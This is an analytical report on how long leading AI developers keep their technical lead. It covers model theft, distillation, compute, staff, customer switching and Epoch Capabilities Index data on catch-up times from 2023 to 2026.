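A finished model is a file, and a thief who copied it could run the model the same day. The thief would also get a good starting point for further training, but the file doesn't contain the training data or a record of how the developer made the model. Stolen research notes or code would be more useful for building the next model.

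*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that either kind of theft could cancel out America's investment in AI, and that developers protected their secrets no better than ordinary technology startups. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) still considers the American lead unreliable for this reason, and says developers are not on track to withstand an attack by a state.

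In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers. We can't use the known cases to estimate how often such thefts happen, because successful ones may go unnoticed.

### The "no moat" memo and what stays inside

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Two months earlier, someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, and hobbyists were soon adapting them on ordinary computers. The engineer argued that hobbyists were solving problems faster and more cheaply than Google, and that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold an advantage by keeping its models secret.

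One of its main examples was Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers had made from LLaMA for about $300. Its developers reported that it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. But the $300 covered only the last step of training, which used conversations with ChatGPT as data, and Meta had already paid for the pretraining. Later that month, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style well but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy and other skills.

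The memo correctly predicted that methods would spread and that a given capability would soon become cheap, but it wrongly suggested that the frontier itself would be open to everyone. Epoch AI finds that open models have stayed behind the best closed ones by a roughly constant lag, and thinks compute is the main reason. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

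Developers also became more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 disclosed neither. Google began to hide the reasoning of its Gemini models, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation.

Practical experience with very large training runs is hard to copy even when nobody hides it. A rival can hire some of the engineers who have it, but they may depend on software and colleagues they leave behind.

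A developer can also keep its strongest models to itself or offer them only to selected customers. That prevents distillation but gives up sales, and Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to its models soon. Restrictions by country have been only partly effective. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but buyers there reach it through resellers known as transfer stations, which disguise where a request comes from. Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, appeared in only one of the misuse cases described in the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and that case was distillation.

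Export rules mostly limit what a follower can do with its knowledge, by restricting the chips it can buy. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers but that a lack of compute holds them back. A US rule issued in January 2025 also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

### Can we put a number on the spillover?

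The closest thing to an estimate comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and divided the result (on a logarithmic scale) into four parts:

score = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

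The period effect reflects knowledge that the whole field shares. Between early 2023 and late 2024, this knowledge reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. The developer effect reflects what one company consistently does better than others. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently. Shared and private knowledge contributed about equally to the improvement in the smallest models that could reach a fixed score.

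This supports the idea that a good part of what developers learn stays private, but the method doesn't cleanly separate private from shared knowledge. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a teacher model as part of a developer's advantage. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text generated by OpenAI's models, so some of Microsoft's advantage may be spillover from OpenAI. And if a leader keeps a discovery secret for six months before everyone adopts it, most of the gain shows up as shared progress.

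Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, which would make secrets matter little there. They base this on a comparison between Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, for which they estimate almost 5,000 times as much compute. Llama 2 70B was the best model of 2023 in their data, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. If frontier compute grew 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports, it would have grown only about 13-fold between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Their estimate of compute's share is therefore probably too high. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress supports the same conclusion.

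We also can't convert an even split into a value of s without knowing how many developers there are. If half of each developer's effective experience comes from its rivals, s would have to be 1 with two equally large developers, but only 0.11 with ten, because each would have nine rivals to learn from. Universities and chip makers also contribute to shared progress, which lowers s further.

For a leader that wants time for safety work, how fast its methods leak matters as much as how many leak. If all of them leak eventually and algorithmic efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a rival that gets them after two weeks, as in the rumor about Anthropic and o1, needs 7 percent more compute than the leader for an equally good model. A rival that gets them after four months, the time between o1 and R1, needs 1.8 times as much compute as the leader, and one that gets them after seven months, as with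 AlphaFold 2, needs 2.8 times as much. A rival with plenty of chips could cover any of these gaps.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which developers keep many innovations to themselves, and argues that poorer developers still benefit in the long run as long as shared progress does not stop completely. That benefit may come too late to threaten a leader that needs to stay ahead for only a few months. Even a rival that learned every detail on the day of release would usually have to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. It would need less time if it could add the new method to a model it had already pretrained, as developers did with reasoning.

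## What else protects a leading developer?

A rival can pick up a leader's methods within months, but it can't copy the leader's chips, customers or staff. Some of these assets help a developer keep the most capable model. Others mainly protect its revenue, and may keep it rich after a rival has built a better model. A technical lead gives a developer time to test a model before anyone else has one like it. Secure revenue lets it delay a release without losing many customers, but a rival may release a similar model in the meantime.

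OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue even as its lead in model quality shrank. In 2023, its GPT-4 was clearly the best model, and ChatGPT received 39 percent of all spending on generative AI, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, received another 30 percent, and Google had 7 percent. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. OpenAI's newest model still ranked first, but users could be expected to prefer it to Google's best only about 55 percent of the time.

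### Chips, power and money

The clearest case of pre-emption is between countries. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States' share of total AI computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) gave a ratio of roughly seven, and Parrack, at the research group Forethought, puts it at about nine.

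The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research something like 1.9 times as fast. If research speed follows a power law in compute, these two figures imply an exponent a:

3.5^a = 1.9

a = log(1.9) / log(3.5) = 0.51

Research speed would then grow roughly with the square root of compute, so doubling the speed would take almost four times as much compute.

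The exponent depends on two rough estimates. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.49 to 0.54, but a bigger uncertainty is how much research can run in parallel. Parrack assumes that only some of it can, which seems right, since researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. The figure of 1.9 also assumes that both developers have equally capable models, and a better model would itself speed up research.

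Suppose two developers start level and nothing leaks. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, the leader does in six months the research that would take its rival 11.4 months, a lead of 5.4 months. The lead would be 2.7 months with an exponent of 0.3 and 8.4 months with an exponent of 0.7.

Parrack uses the compute advantage to argue that the US has room for pacing, but considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American developers compete. If five American developers split nine units of compute equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American developer would have 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project. With the same exponent, its research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

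A national advantage also doesn't protect one American developer from another. If a developer has 20 percent more compute than an American rival, its research is about 10 percent faster under this exponent, which leaves it little room to pause for several months.

A lead in compute still protects a developer after its methods leak. Epoch AI points out that if a new method helps both sides equally, a ten-fold gap in compute stays a ten-fold gap.

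But a developer has to keep buying chips to maintain its share. According to Epoch AI's Trends in AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If sales had always grown at that rate, the chips sold up to a year ago would make up 40 percent of the total computing power sold to date. A developer that owned half of those chips and had bought none since would now have 20 percent of the total, and 8 percent after another year without buying.

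Sites with enough electricity may be harder to replace than chips. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so a rival that starts today can't open one before early 2029, though it may be able to rent capacity sooner. By then, if sales keep growing at the current rate, chip makers will be selling about seven times as much computing power per quarter as they do now. China may also gain on the US in electricity supply. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware the clearest American advantage but describes energy as China's expanding edge.

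The American lead in chips depends partly on export controls. Anthropic, which competes with the developers these controls restrict, warns that Chinese companies could catch up if the US leaves loopholes open.

The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two days. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. So a developer with much less compute can still complete a frontier training run, and the owner of a huge site benefits mainly by running more experiments and serving more customers.

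Money is probably the easiest of these assets for a newcomer to bring from elsewhere. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier. OpenAI also tried to keep capital from its rivals by asking its investors, including Nvidia, in October 2024 not to fund them. But about a year later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

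### Skilled staff

Researchers like to work where they can run large experiments alongside other good researchers. Korinek and Vipra conclude that developers with plenty of compute hire more easily, while newcomers often have to pay a premium to attract people from the leaders. Training a researcher takes years, so higher salaries can't quickly increase the supply. Wang adds that many Chinese researchers move to the US for the pay, the compute and the colleagues.

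But having the most experts does not guarantee a lead. In 2019, Google (including DeepMind) had more papers than any other organization at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference (Vipra and Korinek, 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*). Google researchers had also invented the Transformer, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a commercial success.

A richer company can sometimes hire a whole team at once. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Skilled staff help a developer stay ahead, but they seem to move to companies with more money and compute, so they offer little protection to a developer short of either.

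### Do customers stay?

Customers that call a model from their own software can switch most easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. The most popular model usually held first place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. None of the ten leading models at the end of the year had existed ten months before, and four months before the end of the year they held only 20 percent of the market.

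OpenAI's early start evidently did not secure it first place in this market. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare models, so its data probably overstate how readily other businesses switch. Prices do not seem to explain the turnover. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) used data up to February 2026 and found that the posted prices of individual models barely moved. Sellers appear to win customers mainly by releasing better models.

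Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90 percent of their usage to a single model. These firms seem to try alternatives without dividing their work among them. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took most of their customers from older Sonnet models, which suggests that some buyers are loyal to a developer even though they often change models.

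When developers overtake one another quickly, customers can have less reason to switch. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, and a rival offers an equally good one for 20 percent less. Switching would require rewriting and retesting the company's software, at a cost of $100,000. If its current supplier will match the price within three months, switching saves only $50,000, which doesn't cover that cost. If the supplier will need a year, switching saves $200,000. A developer that falls behind may therefore lose few customers unless it stays behind for long.

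This kind of loyalty gives a developer time for safety work. A developer that expects to keep most of its customers for three months after a rival overtakes it can delay a release by about that long, even without a technical lead.

Developers are trying to make switching harder. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, describes their move from selling tokens to selling agents, seats and tools built into a customer's daily work. Watkins interprets this as an attempt to turn a model, which loses value quickly, into something more lasting. The OECD, in *Artificial Intelligence markets*, expects security worries to make switching harder too. Once a company has connected an AI agent to its internal systems, changing supplier means rechecking those connections, and large technology firms can sell the agent and the security software together.

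Consumers have other reasons to stay. A flat monthly subscription costs the same however little someone uses it, so few people want to pay for two. Habit matters too, and Korinek and Vipra think it makes a dominant position much more stable. Consistent with this, ChatGPT kept its lead in users at least through late 2024, after several rivals had nearly matched its models. It is harder to establish how much of that lead has survived the growth of Gemini and Claude, because the OECD notes that data on market shares are difficult to obtain. The OECD also finds that leadership in quality and price now lasts only a few months, so ChatGPT has had to hold its users without a lasting technical advantage.

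### What a developer learns from its users

More users produce more data, which could improve the product and attract still more users. Hagiu and Wright (2020) modeled this loop in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* and contrasted it with ordinary learning by doing, as when an aircraft maker's experience lowers the cost of its next plane. User data instead improve the product, so customers will pay more for it, and it can improve while they are still using it.

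Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone. A chatbot developer does this when it studies millions of conversations to find common mistakes. Within-user learning adapts the product to one customer. An assistant that keeps a record of someone's past projects may be more useful to that person than a more capable one without that record.

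Across-user learning can support a technical lead, but its value depends on how fast the benefit of extra data shrinks. As an illustration, suppose that with N million users a product reaches this share of its best possible quality:

quality = N / (N + 10)

A leader with twice as many users as its follower loses most of its advantage as both grow. If the leader has 10 million users, it reaches 50 percent and the follower reaches 33 percent, a gap of 17 points. The gap falls to about 8 points when the leader has 100 million users and to 1 point when it has 1 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which rapidly diminishing returns can favor the firm that is behind.

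Within-user learning works more like a switching cost. It keeps existing customers but offers nothing to someone choosing an assistant for the first time, and it does not help the developer train a more capable model. Customers can also limit this effect by insisting on the right to export their prompts, workflows and test data, as Watkins advises.

Hagiu and Wright are cautious about both kinds. In *Is knowledge power?*, they write that learning from data does not guarantee a lasting barrier against rivals, and in a companion article they argue that the network effects created by such learning are usually weaker than ordinary ones. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* adds that newcomers can buy training data or get it from open collections.

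These judgments date from 2025 or earlier, and agents may have made them somewhat outdated. A developer could learn more from a record of an agent completing a long task, with the customer's corrections, than from a short chat. But it can use such records only if its customers permit it, and many businesses do not.

### Will the market shrink to a few developers?

Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023 that the market for the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could, because it spreads the cost of training over more customers. They also thought a first mover would keep its advantage only if it continued to invest heavily in products, marketing and distribution.

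We can put the argument roughly as a formula:

number of developers the market can support = customers' payments minus running costs / cost of keeping up with the frontier

The number of developers the market can support is the total amount customers pay above the cost of running the models, divided by what each developer must spend to keep up. If that total is $50 billion a year and keeping up costs each developer $5 billion, the market can support ten. Suppose the cost of keeping up then rises 3.5-fold in a year, like the cost of training frontier models. The market can support only five developers if the total doubles, but still ten if it also grows 3.5-fold. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether the total or the cost of keeping up would grow faster.

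The OECD finds that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price has so far risen, from two to eight over three years. In their 2024 revision, Korinek and Vipra described competition so fierce that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Firms can't recover their training costs at such prices, so investors have to keep funding them.

Competition could still leave only a few AI developers. Korinek and Vipra note that digital platforms in the early 2000s also competed at a loss for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper on early competition in AI, attributes that outcome partly to network effects and data feedback loops. Network effects are much weaker for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains little when another person signs up. If only a few AI developers survive, the more likely cause is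 the rising cost of staying at the frontier, which favors the best-funded company rather than the first mover.

### The costs of going first

A leader has to pay to find out which ideas work, and a well-informed follower may avoid part of that expense. The leader also buys its chips earlier. Since a dollar buys 49 percent more computing performance each year, a rival could match chips that cost $10 billion a year ago for $6.7 billion, and chips that cost $10 billion two years ago for $4.5 billion. Timing matters a lot because the improvement comes in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer that placed a large order just before the jump got much less performance for its money, but it had the chips while its rival was waiting, and old chips keep earning money as long as compute is scarce.

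Watkins argues that once anyone can download a model with a given capability, no seller can charge much for that capability. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021, and three years later models of the same quality cost 6 cents. But OpenAI's first reasoning model again launched at $60. A leader can therefore charge a high price only for what cheap models can't yet do.

Many customers don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. A technical lead brings in little extra revenue from such customers.

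Even so, open-weight models have taken less of the market than their low prices suggest. They cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, but supplied under 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. If that price gap held throughout the market, they would account for at most about 4 percent of spending. Customers apparently pay for qualities that benchmarks don't measure, perhaps reliability or a brand they trust.

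That may be changing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that companies across the American economy already widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier in performance. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud services can host these models for customers anywhere, so the US advantage in chips does not fully protect American developers' sales.

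Loyal customers help a developer stay at the frontier if it spends the revenue from them on compute. Parrack's exponent implies that a developer with twice its rival's revenue would do research about 1.4 times as fast if it bought twice as much compute. But some rivals can pay for chips with profits from other businesses. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, and Google can pay for Gemini in the same way. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology firms will make $660 billion of capital investments in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. A company that depends on selling AI models has to earn or borrow the money to match them.

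## How long do leads at the frontier last?

Since 2024, when a company has reached a new level of capability, another American developer has usually matched it one and a half to four months later. Chinese developers, whose best models are mostly open-weight, have usually taken four to eight months. These figures are based on public releases, and a developer may have used a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it.

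### Converting index points to months

We can date a lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only after the follower has matched the leader's score. While a gap is still open, we can divide it by the speed at which the best score rises. Epoch AI puts that speed at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points / 14

A 7-point gap then equals six months of progress. Among earlier models, the best score rose only 6 points a year, so the same gap would have equaled 14 months. The rate has also varied since 2024. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the best score rose from 150.3 to 161.7, or about 21 points a year, which would make a 7-point gap equal to four months.

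The scores are uncertain too. For the newest models, Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend about 3 points in each direction, equivalent to 2.6 months of progress at the average rate. A typical lead between American developers is only slightly longer than that, so a single measured lead may not be real. The average of several leads is more reliable.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated its backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. But scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after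 its announcement (90 percent interval 8.7 to 14.4 months). A leader planning a delay needs the forward-looking figure, which is less certain because it is a forecast.

### Eight levels of capability

Epoch AI's scores from September 1, 2026 show who first reached each multiple of five points from 125 to 160, and how much later others did.

| Score | First developer | Second developer | First Chinese developer |
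|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | OpenAI (GPT-4, March 2023) | Anthropic, 11.6 months | Alibaba, 14.8 months |
| 130 | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | OpenAI, 2.8 months | DeepSeek, 6.2 months |
| 135 | OpenAI (o1-preview, September 2024) | Google, 3.0 months | DeepSeek, 4.3 months |
| 140 | OpenAI (o1, December 2024) | Anthropic, 2.3 months | DeepSeek, 5.3 months |
| 145 | OpenAI (o3, April 2025) | Google, 1.6 months | Moonshot, 6.7 months |
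| 150 | OpenAI (GPT-5, August 2025) | Google, 3.4 months | Z.ai, 8.0 months |
| 155 | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | Anthropic, 4.1 months | Moonshot, 7.1 months |
| 160 | OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026) | Anthropic, 1.5 months | none by September 2026 |

The median lead over the next developer was 2.8 months, excluding GPT-4. The median lead over the first Chinese developer was about six and a half months, excluding the level that no Chinese developer had reached.

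Small differences in score can greatly change these numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 in February 2026. If it had scored 0.02 points higher, Anthropic would have reached 155 after 1.8 months instead of 4.1.

The developer with the highest public score changed nine times between March 2023 and September 2026. OpenAI led for about 80 percent of that time, Anthropic for 16 percent and Google for 3 percent. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. Some margins were too small to be sure that the lead had changed. For example, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points.

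The lead in these data last changed in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic first by a single point, for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 (ProPakistani, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's best model was 0.8 points behind Fable 5, or less than a month. Google was 5.4 points behind (4.6 months), xAI 6.3 points (5.4 months) and Meta 7.3 points (6.3 months). OpenAI released its next model that month, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as the most intelligent in the world, so Anthropic's lead may also have been short.

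### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 until the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag seems to have grown slightly.

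Four months looks like a low estimate. At the frontier's average speed, 8 points takes almost seven months. Faster progress that winter explains part of the difference, since 8 points takes 4.6 months at 21 points a year. But the Chinese open-weight models that reached 150 and 155 took eight and seven months, respectively.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but it uses its own tests, some of them secret. Each additional 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance.

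The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in skill at cyberattacks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

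By October, Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its cyber lag as six to seven months. The two studies used different tests, so we can't tell whether the lag had grown again. The same list gives a lag of about seven months for working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture.

Other indexes show smaller gaps. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 4.5 points lower than GPT-5.4, and the frontier had passed its score 6.9 months earlier. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. This percentage doesn't convert directly into months, and a small difference in score can take a long time to close if progress on the remaining tasks is slow.

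Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same range for the gap between open and closed models, based on external data.

### How rivals caught up with GPT-4, o1 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and Anthropic matched it with Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. That lead of almost a year is the longest in the data but one of the least certain, because the 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If we hold the other scores fixed and use the bottom of the interval, Anthropic caught up in August 2023 with a smaller model, Claude Instant. If we use the top, the first rival to catch up was Google, in September 2024.

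The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, followed on September 12, 2024, with scores of 135.8 and 136.6. DeepSeek's R1 passed both 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025. By then OpenAI had released the full o1, which scored 142.7. R1 was 3 points short of that on this index, although it is often remembered as the model that caught up with o1. Google passed the full o1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 3.4 months after o1's release. The first Chinese model to pass it was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in July, 7.2 months after o1's release.

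R1 also seems to have been less useful than its scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that businesses pay for.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected partners. Epoch AI has no score for it, but scaling01 used Anthropic's in-house figures to estimate a score of 161, with a 90 percent interval of 158 to 166. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23 with a score of 161.7, so by that estimate OpenAI caught up in 16 days. At the low end of the interval, OpenAI would have already passed Mythos Preview in March with GPT-5.4 Pro, while at the high end no public model would have matched it by September.

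Cyber test results are evidence that a rival can catch up quickly. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. Both exceeded AISI's earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Other developers were much slower, and by September the best public models from Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies all scored below 158.

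OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 Pro was almost as fast. Google took first place when it released the model on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2. A developer can't build a frontier model from scratch in 23 days, so OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.2 well before it saw Google's model. Such a quick catch-up is evidence of parallel research rather than copying.

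### What distorts the dates

Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The best public model at the time scored 156.2. The public got a similarly capable model, Fable 5, on June 9, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff. OpenAI took 1.9 months to catch up if measured from February 24, compared with 16 days from the announcement. But OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 before releasing it, so the true lead could have been shorter or longer than either figure.

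Public release dates probably understate American companies' lead over Chinese developers, because American companies test their models for longer before release. scaling01 thinks this could add about a month to the lead.

The gap between internal and public models may have grown in the summer of 2026. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and that OpenAI had paused some development over safety concerns. On September 1, the best public score was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's trend line, equivalent to 2.3 months. That fits Siegler's account, but the shortfall was within the normal range of variation. When leaders hold models back, followers appear to catch up even if they make no unusual progress.

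Companies also choose release dates for commercial reasons. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. If we count from the announcement, OpenAI's lead at the 145-point level grows from 1.6 months to 5.5, and Google's brief lead that spring disappears. (OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.) On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A company with a finished model has good reason to time its release around a rival's, though the shared date could be a coincidence.

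Followers can make a gap look smaller by training for well-known benchmarks or by choosing which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier rather than eight. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96 percent. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate software into another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese company, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

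Moonshot's own tests of Kimi K3 had similar gaps in coverage. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks, but none of these covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents, as scaling01 notes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. K3 could not solve the hardest levels of a test of exploit writing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A follower can therefore be five months behind overall but much further behind in one of the skills that matter most for safety.

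Even independent benchmarks cover only some of what models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress mostly on tests of programming and math, where a computer can check the answers. Leads in skills that are harder to grade, such as judging which research idea is worth pursuing, could be longer or shorter. Tests also become less useful for comparing models when scores are near the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent or more on three difficult benchmarks, and a rival that reaches the same scores may still be less capable.

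### Does the record fit an experience curve?

If each developer kept what it learned to itself, the most experienced one would stay ahead, and its lead would hold steady or grow. OpenAI's record partly fits this prediction, since it was the first to reach seven of the eight levels in the table.

Some of that success comes from what OpenAI chose to sell. Its Pro models, which use more computation for each answer, were the first to reach 155 and 160. Without them, OpenAI would have reached 155 only in February 2026, on the day Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.02 points of it, and Anthropic would have reached 160 first, by a month. OpenAI may also have stayed near the top because of its researchers or its compute rather than its early start.

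Newcomers have done better than a proprietary experience curve would predict. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the company was little more than two years old, and its model was 0.6 points behind the best model, a gap of about two weeks. Google had more experience with the underlying technology than anyone, but it started behind OpenAI, caught up, led twice and fell behind again.

Much of the fall in the typical lead, from almost a year for GPT-4 to about three months, reflects faster progress, so it is weaker evidence that knowledge leaks quickly than it first appears. For most of GPT-4's time in front, its closest rival was about 5 points behind, a gap that would last only about four months at today's speed. Rivals are not necessarily much closer in capability than they were in 2023.

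Chinese developers fit the prediction of a steady gap better. They reached the levels from 130 to 155 four to eight months after the leaders, with no clear sign of catching up. But a company would show the same pattern if it copied everything the leader did with a half-year delay, or if it had equally good methods but fewer chips. So we can't infer from the steady gap how much of the leaders' knowledge stays private.

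Changes of leader are more informative, because a developer that only copies can't overtake. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all overtaken one another, so each must have had good ideas of its own or made better use of shared ones. The frontier looks more like a race between well-funded research teams than Henderson's market, in which the firm with the most experience stays ahead.

One recent development points the other way. By September 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that scored above 160, and Google, which had led the previous November, was more than four months behind. Google's best-scoring model that summer came from its smaller and cheaper Flash line, so the gap may partly reflect what it chose to release. If OpenAI and Anthropic continue to widen their lead, private learning will become a more plausible explanation, especially if their own models are speeding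 up their research.

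## Could AI that does AI research make a short lead permanent?

Google closed most of its gap with the leaders within two months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place.

Leads might last longer if AI models take over AI research. A developer with better models would then improve them faster, and each advance would speed up the next. An AI developer's experience might lower the cost of its next model and also help it learn faster, whereas Boeing's experience lowered the cost of its next bomber but did not make Boeing learn faster.

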